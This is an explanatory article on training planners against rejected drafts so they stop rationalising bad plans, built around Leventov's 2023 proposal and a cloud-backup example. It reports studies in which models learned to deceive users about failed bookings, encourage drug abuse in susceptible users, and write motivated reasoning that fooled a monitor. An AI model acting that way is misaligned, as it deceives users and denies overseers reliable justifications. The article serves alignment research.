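# Training on rejected plans to stop a planner justifying bad ones

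## How a model comes to justify plans it should reject

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a plan and explain why it is good. People who plan with these models often lack the time or knowledge to check the plan itself, so they rely on the explanation. But a model can learn to give a good-sounding explanation for almost any plan, including an arbitrary or self-serving one. Training on rejected plans, a method proposed in 2023, is meant to prevent this. One model drafts a plan, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it. The developers keep the discarded versions and train a planning model to be less likely to produce similar plans.

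### The cloud bill

Suppose a firm pays $40,000 a month for rented servers and storage, and asks an AI agent (a model that can use software tools as well as write text) to cut the bill by a quarter. The agent proposes deleting the nightly backups of the customer database, which cost $10,000 a month. It tells the manager that nobody has restored a backup in eighteen months and that the database already runs as two live copies in separate data centres, so the firm is paying for a third copy it never uses. All of this may be true, but the plan is still bad. A second live copy protects against a broken machine but not against a mistaken deletion, which the system repeats on both copies within seconds.

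The proposed deletion is the *plan*, a course of action for a given situation. The note is its *justification*, any text a model gives in support of a plan, whether before or after it. The manager is the *judge*, the person or, quite often, another model that reads a plan with its justification and approves or rejects it.

*Policy* is the technical name for the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. With x for the situation and y for the output, π(y | x) stands for that probability. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. Such products get absurdly small. A 200-token plan whose tokens each had a probability of one half would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore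 work with the logarithm, the *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum and gives a manageable −139 or so for the same text. If the agent writes the plan p and then the justification j, the log-probability of the whole splits in two:

log π(p, j | x) = log π(p | x) + log π(j | x, p)

The term log π(p | x) measures how likely the agent is to propose the plan, and log π(j | x, p) measures how likely it is to write this justification given the plan. Training can change one of them a lot while barely changing the other, which is a major reason the model comes to justify plans it should reject.

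Training uses examples to change these numbers. A *negative example* is an output whose probability the developers want to lower. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same situation, with a label showing which is better. For the cloud bill, one output might be a plan to delete the backups, and the other a more ordinary plan to switch off the test servers at night and move old logs to cheaper storage. The second plan saves $8,000 but misses the target.

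### What makes a justification a rationalisation

A *rationalisation* here means a justification that would sound about as good if the plan were bad, so it is no evidence of the plan's quality. Suppose that 70% of the agent's plans are sound, and that it writes a convincing note for 95% of the sound plans and 95% of the bad ones. A manager who reads a convincing note should still put the chance that the plan is sound at 70%. If the agent wrote a convincing note for only 19% of its bad plans, reading one would raise that chance to about 92%.

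The definition depends on a comparison between plans, so nobody can identify a rationalisation for certain by reading one text closely. An agent whose notes fail to justify a plan whenever it is bad could write those same sentences about a firm where the backups really were redundant, and there they would be informative. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a clear example of models failing this kind of comparison. They asked models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered Yes to both and gave a superficially coherent argument each time. Either argument might seem sound on its own, but together they give no evidence about which is bigger.

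Rationalisation differs from an honest mistake. If the agent deletes the backups because an outdated inventory lists them as duplicates, its note is wrong but still follows from the information it had, and it would have written a different note if the inventory had been right. Rationalisation also differs from lying. A lie contradicts the information the model has, and nothing in the rationalised backup note does. This is partly why rationalisation is hard to police, since a fact-checker would approve the note. A manager who asks for the best possible case for dropping the backups gets one-sided advocacy, which does little harm as long as every reader knows who asked for it.

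### Two rewards with nothing between them

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, used the board game Go as an example in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. Since strong Go programs and models that can talk already exist, she thought developers could train a single model that takes in the board and a question and outputs a move and an explanation of it. They would reward the moves based on whether the program won, and the explanations based on whether human listeners found them good. Cotra thought it was much harder to see how to make the explanation reflect why the program played the move.

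When the program plays a bad move in such training and loses the game, the loss lowers π(p | x), the probability of that move in that position. The listener who marks the explanation is a far weaker player than the program and cannot calculate whether the move was sound. A weak player can assess only whether the explanation is clear, fits the stones on the board, and appeals to principles that Go teachers approve of. A fluent writer can do all of that for a bad move, so the listener gives a high mark, which raises π(j | x, p), the probability of that explanation given that move. A frank remark that the program could find nothing better would probably have earned a lower mark. No one compares the explanations of good moves with those of bad moves and rewards a difference between them. After enough games, we should expect the program to have a persuasive explanation for any move it is at all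 likely to play.

How far a model learns to justify bad plans depends on who judges its explanations. A judge who can check the plan will mark down a persuasive explanation of a bad one, which ties the reward for explaining to the quality of the plan. The real reasons for a strong move may also be the easiest persuasive thing to write about it, in which case explanations of good moves would happen to be accurate. But people most want explanations where they cannot check. The cloud bill is also worse than Go in one respect, because even the reward for results is wrong. Deleting the backups cuts the bill by $10,000 next month, but it may be two years before somebody needs one. An agent rewarded for monthly savings and for the manager's approval earns both rewards.

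People seem to work in a similar way. In *The Righteous Mind*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that they reach conclusions by intuition and then produce reasons for them. If that is right and also holds for artificial planners, it suggests asking for less than Cotra does. A planner may have no stored record of what caused its choice, in which case no training could make it report the true causes. It could still meet the weaker requirement that worse plans get worse justifications. Haidt also thinks that people can retrain their intuitions over time through reasoning and argument, so reasons produced after a conclusion may still affect later judgments.

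### Justifications that nobody rewarded

Cotra's example was a thought experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an actual experiment on the small models of the time. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of outputs to compare. In each round, the newest version of the model talked to the simulated users, they rated it, and the researchers trained it on the ratings. The conversations came from about 128,000 starting prompts and covered therapy-style talk, help with bookings, advice on risky actions,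 and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug abuse or violence in users who wanted encouragement and rewarded it. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which is a lie by the definition above. Even when only 2% of the therapy users were open to this influence, the model learned to identify them by cues in their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

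Williams and colleagues found the justifications by giving a trained model a hidden scratchpad to reason in before it replied. The model came from a therapy run with 10% susceptible users, and they showed it the same user twice, changing only the character traits. Its reasoning almost always defended the harmful reply as good for the user, occasionally by misreading the case description. Reasoning first almost never led the model to drop the harmful reply. The model also reliably justified what it had written when the researchers asked it to afterwards. They report these findings qualitatively, without rates.

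The result is important because the training had contained no scratchpad reasoning. The model's private justifications came to fit its behaviour even though nobody had rewarded them, so the account with two separate rewards is incomplete. Rewarding the action alone can be enough to produce text that supports it. Williams and colleagues speculate that the model carried over into its scratchpad the justifications it had learned to give users, but they did not test this. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by rewarding explanations more carefully.

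The researchers also tried something a little like training on rejected plans. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, vetoed harmful conversations before training, and in one variant the researchers added the vetoed conversations to the training data as negative examples. Vetoing often reduced the harm, but no variant was clearly best, and the advantages of using negative examples and of using a finer, five-point veto did not add together. In the booking setting, vetoing stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip. After failing to book a flight, it raised a doubt about the weather in New York, which is close to a pure rationalisation.

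This carries over only weakly to rejected plans. An outside model chose the vetoed conversations because they were harmful, whereas a rejected plan is a draft that a better plan replaced. The simulated users also kept rewarding the bad behaviour throughout, so the negative examples worked against the main reward.

### Justifications that win over a monitor

Micah Carroll, who shared first authorship of that study, published another the following year that kept written reasoning in the training. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) imitated a common fix, in which developers add an instruction against a bad habit that a model learned in training. They wanted to know what happens to the model's reasoning when the habit and the instruction conflict.

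The researchers again used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had it write a chain of thought (reasoning set down before the answer) throughout. They trained it separately on five habits. One was complying with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The other four were recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate reward or the larger delayed reward in simple two-way choices. For every training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and the researchers gave KTO the best-scoring one as the chosen response and the worst-scoring one as the rejected response. They did ten rounds of this on 230 to 238 prompts per setting. Then they tested the model on 58 to 62 new prompts with an added "constitution", a short list of principles that required the opposite of what training had rewarded.

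In all five settings, the models followed the constitution less and less as training went on, and their reasoning changed to justify their choices. One model had learned to play safe, although its constitution told it to maximise payoff and accept risk. When the user offered it a garden that might hold hidden treasures or a quieter bamboo grove with a guaranteed benefit, it picked the grove. It reasoned that the guaranteed benefit was the highest potential reward, and that the choice also counted as accepting risk, because it might miss whatever the garden held. Another model, which had learned to take risks although its constitution told it to avoid them, picked the gamble and called the risk manageable.

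Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning towards a conclusion already in mind. To measure it, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, score each chain of thought from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose over training in every setting. In spot-checks, Gemini's judgments closely matched the researchers' own, but the researchers disagreed with a large share of the judgments from Llama 3 8B, the first scorer they tried.

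Howe and Carroll then tested whether the reasoning could fool a monitor, a model that checks answers for violations of the constitution. Their monitor was Llama 3 8B without the extra training. It saw each answer twice, once with only the constitution and once with the chain of thought as well. They counted the cases in which the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but accepted the same answer after reading the reasoning. This count rose over training in all five settings, though the paper shows it only in a chart and gives no figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored the reasoning, was harder to fool, but the paper includes one case, described as rare, where the reasoning misled it. The constitution asked for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model took the immediate reward, arguing that it might not need the larger one in a year. Gemini scored this argument as fully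 genuine.

So a stronger judge mostly saw through a weak model's rationalisations, but developers tend to monitor with small models because they are fast and cheap. Having a small monitor pass doubtful cases to a large one fails here, because a small monitor that accepts the planner's reasoning won't mark the case as doubtful. The experiment also doesn't show whether a strong judge would see through the rationalisations of an equally strong planner.

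The size of the effect is uncertain. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, with about 60 test items, so a single item changes a score by 1.7 percentage points. Every training example rewarded the bad habit, which they concede no serious developer would do. The prompt is a bigger concern because it came close to asking for rationalisation. In the two-way choices, it told the model to say which option it preferred, then explain how each principle supported that option, and finally explain away any conflict. Howe and Carroll also ran a stricter version that told the model to follow the constitution. Compliance was better on average, but in most settings it still declined over training while motivated reasoning increased, though less smoothly than with the original prompt. The effect therefore persisted, but the main results probably overstate it.

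They also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness, which matters for choosing a remedy. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A twisted argument can be faithful in this sense, because it may be what led the model to its answer, but it will still mislead a monitor. Getting a model to report its reasoning truthfully would not be enough if the reasoning is biased towards a fixed conclusion from the start.

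### What discarded plans might add

Both experiments relied on small models, and Howe and Carroll tested only one family. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a simpler form of the same behavior across several model families. They planted a hint in multiple-choice questions. Models could switch to the hinted answer and justify it without mentioning the hint. The researchers could detect this using activations, the numbers inside the network while it runs, taken both before and after the model wrote its reasoning. A signal that appears before the reasoning fits Haidt's account, in which people reach the conclusion first and find reasons afterward.

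A detector alerts a developer to a problem but doesn't change the policy. Penalising the visible reasoning directly is risky, since the model may learn to hide the problem. Another option is to train on the plans a model discards. When a model revises its own draft, the discarded draft usually comes with a plausible justification, and the revision is supposed to be better. In the cloud case, the plan to delete the backups, with its persuasive note, would become the worse half of a preference pair, and the dull plan about test servers, with its own note, would become the better half. Cotra's scheme lacks this kind of comparison, in which both texts sound fine and the label depends on the plan.

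A model could plausibly learn from such pairs to stop proposing that the firm delete its backups, which would lower π(p | x). It is much less obvious that seeing its discarded plans would also make its justifications, π(j | x, p), depend on how good the plans are, so that the model writes a weaker note when it does propose something bad.

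## The 2023 proposal to train against every discarded draft

The idea of training a planner against rejected drafts comes from two posts by the AI safety researcher Roman Leventov (2023) on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work in the field. The idea takes up one paragraph near the end of a much larger design. Leventov had earlier suggested checking an AI's plans with a set of critics, one for each discipline that a plan should respect, such as epistemology, ethics or physics. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, replied that he couldn't picture the code for this, even if only one person's idea of good philosophy or physics counted. Leventov wrote the posts in response. In the design, one model, the teacher, slowly works out exemplary plans, and a second model, the student, learns to produce similar plans quickly. Leventov added in a footnote that he wanted to understand the problem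 better and wasn't suggesting that anyone build the system.

### The teacher's loop

Leventov's teacher is a powerful language model with tools and a shelf of textbooks. He had in mind something of the GPT-5 or GPT-6 class, which did not exist in 2023. The tools include a calculation engine and a knowledge base, and the textbooks cover rationality, epistemology, ethics, game theory, physics and other subjects. The teacher starts from a written description of a situation and works as follows:

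1. It writes a first plan, with reasons why this plan is the best one.
2. It loads a textbook into its context (the text it can attend to at once) and criticises the plan from the standpoint of that book.
3. It checks whether the critique is forced or trivial. If so, it drops the critique and goes on to the next textbook.
4. Otherwise it rewrites the plan and the reasons to meet the critique.
5. After the last textbook it begins again with the first, and it stops when a full pass changes nothing.

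Developers already use shorter critique-and-revision loops to train language models. A *rejected draft* is any version of the plan that the loop replaces, and the *final plan* is the version it stops on.

For the cloud bill, the first draft might be a plan to delete the nightly backups. With the rationality textbook in its context, the teacher could object that eighteen months without a restore is little evidence that the firm doesn't need backups. A firm that needs a backup once in five years on average has a 74% chance of getting through eighteen months without one. The teacher might then propose weekly backups, until an engineering textbook leads it to object that the firm could lose six days of orders. The next version leaves the backups alone, switches off the test servers at night and moves old logs to cheaper storage. With the ethics textbook, the teacher's only complaint is that engineers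 may find the switch-off patronising, and it drops this as forced. Another pass changes nothing, so the loop ends with two rejected drafts, each with persuasive reasons. If there were a dozen textbooks and every book led to a revision in each of two passes, there would be 24 rejected drafts.

Leventov included the check for forced critiques so that the loop would end, since a model asked for a critique can nearly always produce one. The check is also a weak point because he doesn't assign it to a separate model, so the model that argued for the plan also decides whether an objection to it is serious. The models that Howe and Carroll trained explained away principles that conflicted with their choices, and a teacher with the same habit could explain away a sound critique. The loop would then stop early on a bad plan, which the student would learn to imitate.

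### A student that plans without words

By Leventov's estimate, the loop would take dozens of minutes for each plan. He wanted the student to reach a similar plan in one go. He based it on H-JEPA (Hierarchical Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun for a system that predicts and plans using internal representations, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. A plan in the student is a sequence

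z = [s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, s_N]

in which each s represents a state of the world and each a represents an action. People can't read z directly. They read a text, x, which describes the plan and argues for it (so x here is the text and no longer the situation). The student has a policy for each direction between the two:

- P(z) generates a plan from the current state and, usually, a target state.
- P(x | z) writes the description and justification of a given plan.
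- P(z | x) reads a text and reconstructs the plan behind it.

The plan comes before its justification. Leventov considered this a good feature, despite his worry about rationalisation, because it fits Haidt's account of human reasoning, and safety researchers generally favour AI that thinks in human-like ways. He also doubted that reasoning in words is more reliable, since it may be "too easily carried away". The justification could still influence the plan. As the student searches for a better plan by making small changes, it could consider scores for both the plan and its justification before accepting each change. This would help only if bad plans got worse justifications, which is itself in question.

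### How GFlowNet-EM trains the student

The student has to learn z without ever seeing one, because the teacher provides only text. For this, Leventov turned to a method that Hu, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models*, had published a few months earlier. It uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build an object step by step, for instance a plan one action at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the object with the highest reward. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, so a plan with a reward of 3 comes up three times as often as a plan with a reward of 1, and the less rewarding plan doesn't disappear. A common training loss for a sequence of steps τ that ends in z is

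L(τ) = [log(Z · P_F(τ)) − log(R(z) · P_B(τ | z))]²

P_F(τ) is the probability that the policy takes these steps, and R(z) is the reward for the finished object z. Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all objects. P_B(τ | z) is the probability that a second, "backward" policy undoes z by the same route. If only one route leads to each object, P_B equals 1, and the loss is zero exactly when the policy produces z with probability R(z)/Z.

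EM stands for expectation-maximisation, an old statistical method for data with hidden causes that alternates between two steps. In the E-step, the GFlowNet takes a text x and learns to guess the plan z behind it, with the reward P(z)P(x | z). Suppose the text is advice to the firm to stop paying for copies it never uses. The plan could concern duplicate log files, which the student chooses 6% of the time, or the backups, which it chooses 2% of the time, and the student is equally likely to write this text for either plan. The rewards are therefore in a ratio of three to one, so a well-trained GFlowNet guesses the log files 75% of the time and the backups 25%. In the M-step, the student draws one of these guesses and adjusts its other policies to make that plan, and the text given that plan, more probable.

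Without rejected drafts, the student learns only from texts in which the teacher recommends a final plan, so P(x | z) is trained only to recommend. If P(z) later produces a bad plan, P(x | z) will most likely recommend it in the same confident style. This can happen even though nobody in this scheme scores explanations on how good they sound, unlike in Cotra's Go example, where the listeners do.

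### Adding the rejected drafts

Leventov's remedy was to add contrastive learning, which trains a model towards some examples and away from others. Every draft except the final one would serve as a negative example. GFlowNet-EM has no step for this, because each M-step raises the probability of a text from the data and none lowers it. Leventov gave no formula for the extra step and didn't specify how strong it should be or which policy it should change.

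He did say that he wanted the student to represent imperfect plans faithfully in z and avoid generating them. The natural way to do this is for the student to use P(z | x) to infer which hidden plan a rejected draft describes, and then lower P(z) for that plan. This works only if the student identifies the right plan. If it matched the text about deleting backups to the plan about test servers, the penalty would fall on the good plan. Leventov relied on GFlowNet-EM to avoid such errors by preventing *posterior collapse*. The posterior is P(z | x), the student's probabilities for the hidden plan given the text, and the prior is P(z), its probabilities before reading the text.

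### Two meanings of posterior collapse

Researchers use the term for two different failures. Hu and colleagues mean that the learned posterior covers only a few of the plausible explanations of the data. In the example above, the GFlowNet might always guess the log files and never draw the backup plan, so it would get no signal that it had missed a possibility. Their main countermeasure is a "sleep phase", in which the model generates a z, generates an x from it, and then trains P(z | x) to recover that z. Because the z's come from the whole prior, this also trains the GFlowNet on plans it would not have guessed. They also add random exploration and allow an M-step only when the GFlowNet's average loss is below a threshold.

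They tested these measures on a task where the model had to infer the grammatical trees behind English sentences of up to 20 tokens. With the grammar held fixed, the exact score was 5.65 (lower is better). The GFlowNet scored about 5.97 with exploration and a sleep phase, but 8.56 without the sleep phase. When the grammar and the GFlowNet learned together, the sleep phase made less difference (5.70 with it, 5.91 without). Leaving out exploration didn't change the score, though the trees then agreed somewhat less with human-made ones. The threshold seems to have mattered more, because without it the grammar tended to stop using most of its symbols.

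Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, use the more common definition, in which the posterior equals the prior, P(z | x) = P(z), so reading the text reveals nothing about the hidden plan. They prove that this happens exactly when the hidden variable has no effect on the data, meaning P(x | z) is the same for every z. The proof takes one line of Bayes' rule. Since P(z | x) is proportional to P(z)P(x | z), the posterior equals the prior if P(x | z) doesn't vary with z, and the converse follows the same way.

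Their example is a flexible model with two clusters, fitted to 5,000 points drawn from two real clusters. In one best fit, each of the model's clusters matches a real one. In another, both of the model's clusters reproduce the whole dataset, so the label is useless. The model fits the data equally well either way, so guessing z more accurately won't reliably avoid the useless solution. Some training tricks do help in practice, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tricks steering the model away from such solutions.

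Leventov's student could fail in the same way. He would use Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and a Transformer can write a convincing variety of planning documents without using z. The student's separate training in predicting real outcomes would tie z to the world, but it wouldn't make the text depend on z. The sleep phase wouldn't fix this either, because nobody can recover a plan from a text that the plan didn't affect. The threshold result suggests that GFlowNet-EM gives some protection, but it is unknown how much would carry over to plans. Hu and colleagues tested it on a toy clustering problem, grammar and small images of handwritten digits, always with hidden variables that take a limited set of values. They left continuous variables for future work, and Leventov's z consists of continuous representations.

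### Different explanations, equal approval

Leventov believed that if the method prevented collapse in both senses, it would also deal with rationalisation. He described the problem as a disconnection between plans and explanations, in which the student "can justify a wide range of plans with good-sounding explanations", and he thought GFlowNet-EM specifically addresses it. In a comment on another safety proposal, he wrote that people could reasonably expect the explanations to be faithful rather than degenerate or deceptive.

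A small example shows the gap in this argument. Let the student have just two plans, deleting the backups and switching off the test servers, and choose each half the time. For the first it always writes the note about redundant copies. For the second it always writes a different note, about idle machines. *Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(Z; X) = Σ P(z, x) log₂ [P(z, x) / (P(z)P(x))] = 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit

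The mutual information between the plan and the note is one bit, the most that any text could reveal about a choice between two equally likely plans. Nothing has collapsed, and P(z | x) recovers the plan from the note without error. Suppose that the manager approves the plan 90% of the time after reading either note. The *approval gap*, which is how much more often a judge approves justified good plans than justified bad ones, is then zero, and an approved plan is still only 50% likely to be the good one. If the note about the backups were weak enough that the manager approved its plan only 20% of the time, an approved plan would be 82% likely to be the good one, but the mutual information would still be one bit.

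A judge who already knew that deleting the backups was a mistake could work out the plan's quality from the note, because the note reveals the plan, but such a judge would not need a justification. For everyone else, the explanation depends fully on the plan and gives no usable evidence about its quality. Preventing collapse is worth doing, since a text that ignored the plan could hardly track how good the plan was. But it does not prevent rationalisation, so the rejected drafts have to do that.

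As Leventov describes it, the student would mainly learn from the drafts to avoid bad plans. This would help the manager even if the notes got no better. If training cut the share of bad plans from 30% to 5%, the chance that a plan with a convincing note is bad would also fall to 5%. But the manager still could not identify the remaining bad plans from their notes. In situations unlike its training data, the student could also go back to proposing bad plans more often, and the manager would not be able to tell from the notes.

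### What has to hold for the method to work

The teacher has to be trustworthy, and Leventov admitted that the proposal may only move the difficulty of making AI safe from the student to the teacher. The teacher's language model might rely on patterns of thought that no human-readable explanation captures, and these could shape a plan without appearing in the reasons for it. Criticism in words might also fail to bring a plan into line with the theory in a textbook. Leventov expected the critiques to remove most of the unfounded reasoning, and doubted that a model could hide a coherent secret agenda if it had to give thorough scientific explanations. That may underrate the problem, since a plan can be self-serving without a secret agenda. In the cloud case, the agent only has to prefer the plan that meets its savings target. Leventov also wanted the textbooks to contain mature theories that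 agree with each other, and he thought that neither ethics nor the study of consciousness had one yet.

The scheme also depends on each draft being better than the last. The stopping rule only shows that the teacher no longer finds objections it rates as serious. A revision made to follow the ethics textbook might undo an improvement based on the engineering textbook, in which case the better plan becomes a negative example. Leventov's scheme also treats every rejected draft alike, so the first attempt and a version that differs from the final plan by one sentence would both be negative examples.

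The least obvious requirement is that the student can represent a bad plan without choosing it. These goals conflict because the student uses P(z) to infer the plan behind a text, and the penalty lowers P(z). Suppose the student chooses the backup plan 2% of the time and a plan about log files 6% of the time. It would write a certain text with probability 10⁻³ under the backup plan and 10⁻⁶ under the log-file plan. Given that text, it assigns the backup plan a probability of 99.7%. If the negative examples make the student 10,000 times less likely to choose the backup plan, this probability falls to about 3%. The student would then nearly always attribute the text to the log-file plan, and further penalties would fall on that plan instead.

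Long, explicit texts would lessen the problem, because the chance of writing a detailed case for deleting backups to support a plan about log files is far smaller than one in a million. A developer could also label the drafts and the final plans, train the student on both, and request only final plans when using it. Leventov did not discuss the conflict or a way around it.

### Objections and Leventov's replies

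Much of the discussion under the posts was about whether the student was worth building. One commenter asked why anyone who already had a trustworthy teacher would use it to train a second system that was harder to interpret. Leventov replied that the student would be about as interpretable as the teacher, but that while writing he had come to think there was little reason to build it, unless training on sensory data turned out to provide something vital that language models lack. The commenter answered that a language model can already use sensory networks as tools.

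The commenter had expected Leventov to defend the student for its speed. Leventov thought that an agent that needs tens of minutes for a plan is practically as powerful as one that needs a second, though he said he might be wrong. The commenter replied that a faster agent could consider many more plans and scenarios in the same time. Leventov himself added that the student is harder to update, because developers can replace one of the teacher's textbooks, whereas the student is trained on a fixed set. He had guessed that training the student might cost orders of magnitude more than training the teacher's language model, which he put at around a billion dollars, and the textbooks could be out of date by the time training finished.

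Leventov also disagreed with Cotra, who had doubted that training could get a system to tell people everything it knows about why it makes a move. He thought she misunderstood what explanations are. He cited Fields and Levin, who argued in 2022 that no system can fully predict its own future behaviour, and he inferred that no system can fully explain its behaviour either. In his view, a planner produces an explanation on demand, as a check that the plan fits some abstract model of good behaviour, rather than disclosing one it has stored. He thought this applied even to the teacher, since countless explanations it never considered might support its final plan.

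The inference from prediction to explanation is doubtful, because a chess program that logs every position it examines can explain its last move without being able to predict its next game. Leventov's conclusion may well hold for neural networks, but even then it wouldn't excuse rationalisation. Requiring a good explanation is a useful check only if some plans fail it, and none will if the planner can produce a good explanation for any plan. Leventov came close to this point when he suggested a test for the teacher. The test removes the reasons from the final plan, restarts the loop with different reasons for the same plan, and checks whether the critiques now change the plan. If they do, the plan had survived the earlier critiques only because of the original reasons.

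Nobody appears to have published a test of the proposal. Leventov ran no experiments, and the work on GFlowNet-EM involved neither plans nor rejected drafts. The full design would be expensive to try, but a developer can try the step with the drafts separately by running a critique-and-revision loop with an ordinary language model, keeping the drafts and training another language model against them. That model writes its plans in words, so there is no hidden z to infer and no risk of penalising the wrong plan by misreading it. The developer still has to decide whether to penalise the plan, its justification or both, which Leventov left open.

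## Deciding what to penalise: the plan, its justification or both

A planner that writes a plan and then a note in its favour makes two choices, and a penalty on the whole text falls on both. Write z for the plan and x for its justification, as Leventov did, and s for the situation. Without logarithms, the earlier split into plan and justification is a product:

π(z, x | s) = π(z | s) × π(x | z, s)

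Suppose the agent with the cloud bill proposes deleting the backups with probability 0.20 and, having proposed it, writes its note about redundant copies with probability 0.05. (A real note would have a far smaller probability, but the argument is the same.) The pair has a probability of 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010. The teacher rejected this draft, so the developers train the agent until the pair is half as likely. The agent can reach 0.005 in two ways:

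- It proposes the deletion half as often and defends it as before: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.
- It proposes the deletion as often as before and uses this note half as often: 0.20 × 0.025 = 0.005.

The training loss depends only on the product of the plan's probability and the note's probability given that plan, so halving either one gives the same loss, but only making the plan rarer helps the manager. If the agent keeps the plan's probability unchanged and halves the note's, the lost probability goes to other wordings. If it had twenty equally persuasive notes at 0.05 each, the other nineteen would rise to about 0.051, and the manager would still get the deletion plan one time in five, always with a persuasive note.

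When the penalty covers both the plan and the note defending it, the agent may learn to reword the note instead of changing the plan. The note's length adds to this risk, because training sums the gradient from every token and a note is usually much longer than its plan. To halve the probability of a 200-token note, each token has to become only 0.35% less likely on average, compared with 3.4% for a 20-token plan. The agent won't necessarily reword the note, since the same network weights produce both parts, but nothing in the penalty directs the change towards the plan.

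### Four contrasts

Developers can remove some of the ambiguity by choosing what goes into each preference pair. Training on pairs raises the log-probability of the better output relative to the worse one, so any factor that the two outputs share cancels out. Four pairs for the cloud bill show the options:

| Contrast | Better output | Worse output | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans alone | Switch off test servers | Delete backups | The plan |
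| Plans with notes | Switch off test servers, with its note | Delete backups, with its note | The plan, the note or both |
| Swapped notes | A plan with its own note | The same plan with another plan's note | The note |
| Candour | Delete backups, with a statement of what is wrong with it | Delete backups, with a defence | The note |

Penalising *plans alone* puts the whole penalty on π(z | s), the factor that should fall. A plan is also text, so the agent can still reword it, and "delete the nightly backups" can return as "retire the redundant snapshots". Developers can reduce this by having the agent write plans as commands or entries in a fixed format. A bigger limit, which Leventov's student would also face, is that the bad plans that survive training will probably keep their convincing notes. The notes might even get worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes cases in which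 reward models (models that score other models' outputs) gave poorer reasons for their verdicts after training on the verdicts alone. Training on reasons and verdicts together prevented this. Those models were judges, so the result is only suggestive for planners.

Training on complete drafts gives *plans with notes*, which has the same ambiguity as the worked example. The model can also learn any difference between the two notes. If notes on final plans tend to be longer or more hedged, it may learn to write longer or more hedged notes. When the plan comes first, a developer can easily avoid these problems by computing the loss on the plan's tokens only. Those tokens don't depend on a note written after them, so this amounts to *plans alone*.

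*Swapped notes* trains the model to write text that fits the plan. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows why a developer might need it. The researchers trained a model to write the reasoning for a given answer, but with ordinary training it tended to ignore the answer. They attributed this to the reasoning being much longer than the answer. To fix it, they added a loss that compares the average log-probability per token of reasoning that leads to correct answers with that of reasoning that leads to incorrect ones, and applies until the first exceeds the second by a set margin.

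But a justification can fit its plan perfectly and still mislead, like the student's two notes that the manager approved equally often. Training on swapped notes would produce a student that writes such notes. If the plan is bad, this training would make a tailored defence of it more likely, because that defence is labelled the better output of the pair.

*Candour* is the only one of the four that both directly lowers the probability of a persuasive note for a bad plan and supplies a replacement. The critique-and-revision loop has already produced most of that replacement. For the deletion plan, developers can rewrite the teacher's objection, that eighteen months without a restore proves little, as an honest note in the agent's voice. They also need the reverse pair for good plans, with a sound defence as the better output and invented flaws as the worse one. Otherwise the agent may learn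 to criticise every plan it proposes, and the manager would approve good and bad plans equally rarely. Even with both kinds of pair, the agent has to recognise a bad plan in a new situation before it can write the right note.

### When the reasoning comes before the plan

Many models now reason before they answer, and this changes which penalty is safe. With r for the reasoning, the probability becomes π(r | s) × π(z | r, s). Suppose the agent argues for deleting the backups with probability 0.25 and then proposes the deletion 80% of the time, and no other reasoning leads to that plan. The plan again has a probability of 0.20. Training can halve this by making the argument rarer (0.125 × 0.80 = 0.10), or by keeping the argument as common but making the plan less likely to follow it (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10). The bad plan is equally rare either way, but in the second case the agent argues for deleting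 the backups and then proposes something else 60% of the time, so a monitor can no longer predict much from its reasoning.

So computing the loss only on the plan's tokens is a poor choice here, though it is safe when the plan comes first. The penalty should also cover the reasoning, ideally where it went wrong. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a way to do this for small reasoning models. When a detector finds an unfaithful sentence, the method keeps the sound reasoning before it and samples a new continuation from there, so that training compares attempts with the same beginning. For the cloud bill, both attempts would share the list of costs and diverge where one treats eighteen months without a restore as proof.

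The *swapped notes* contrast also changes, and now compares a plan that follows from some reasoning with one that doesn't. *Candour* mostly becomes ordinary good planning, since an agent that lists an option's fatal flaws before choosing should then reject that option. If the agent also writes a note to the manager afterwards, the note is a third factor, π(x | r, z, s), which developers can treat like any other justification that follows a plan.

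### Teaching models to follow their reasons

The early experiments put the reasoning first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose this order in *SCOTT* because a rationale written after the answer cannot influence it. They had examined 100 random rationales from GPT-3 and found that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% failed to justify the answer. They then had a 20-billion-parameter teacher write rationales for both right and wrong answers, and trained a 3-billion-parameter student to give whichever answer the rationale supported. For wrong answers, they applied the loss only to the answer tokens, so the student did not learn to write the bad rationales.

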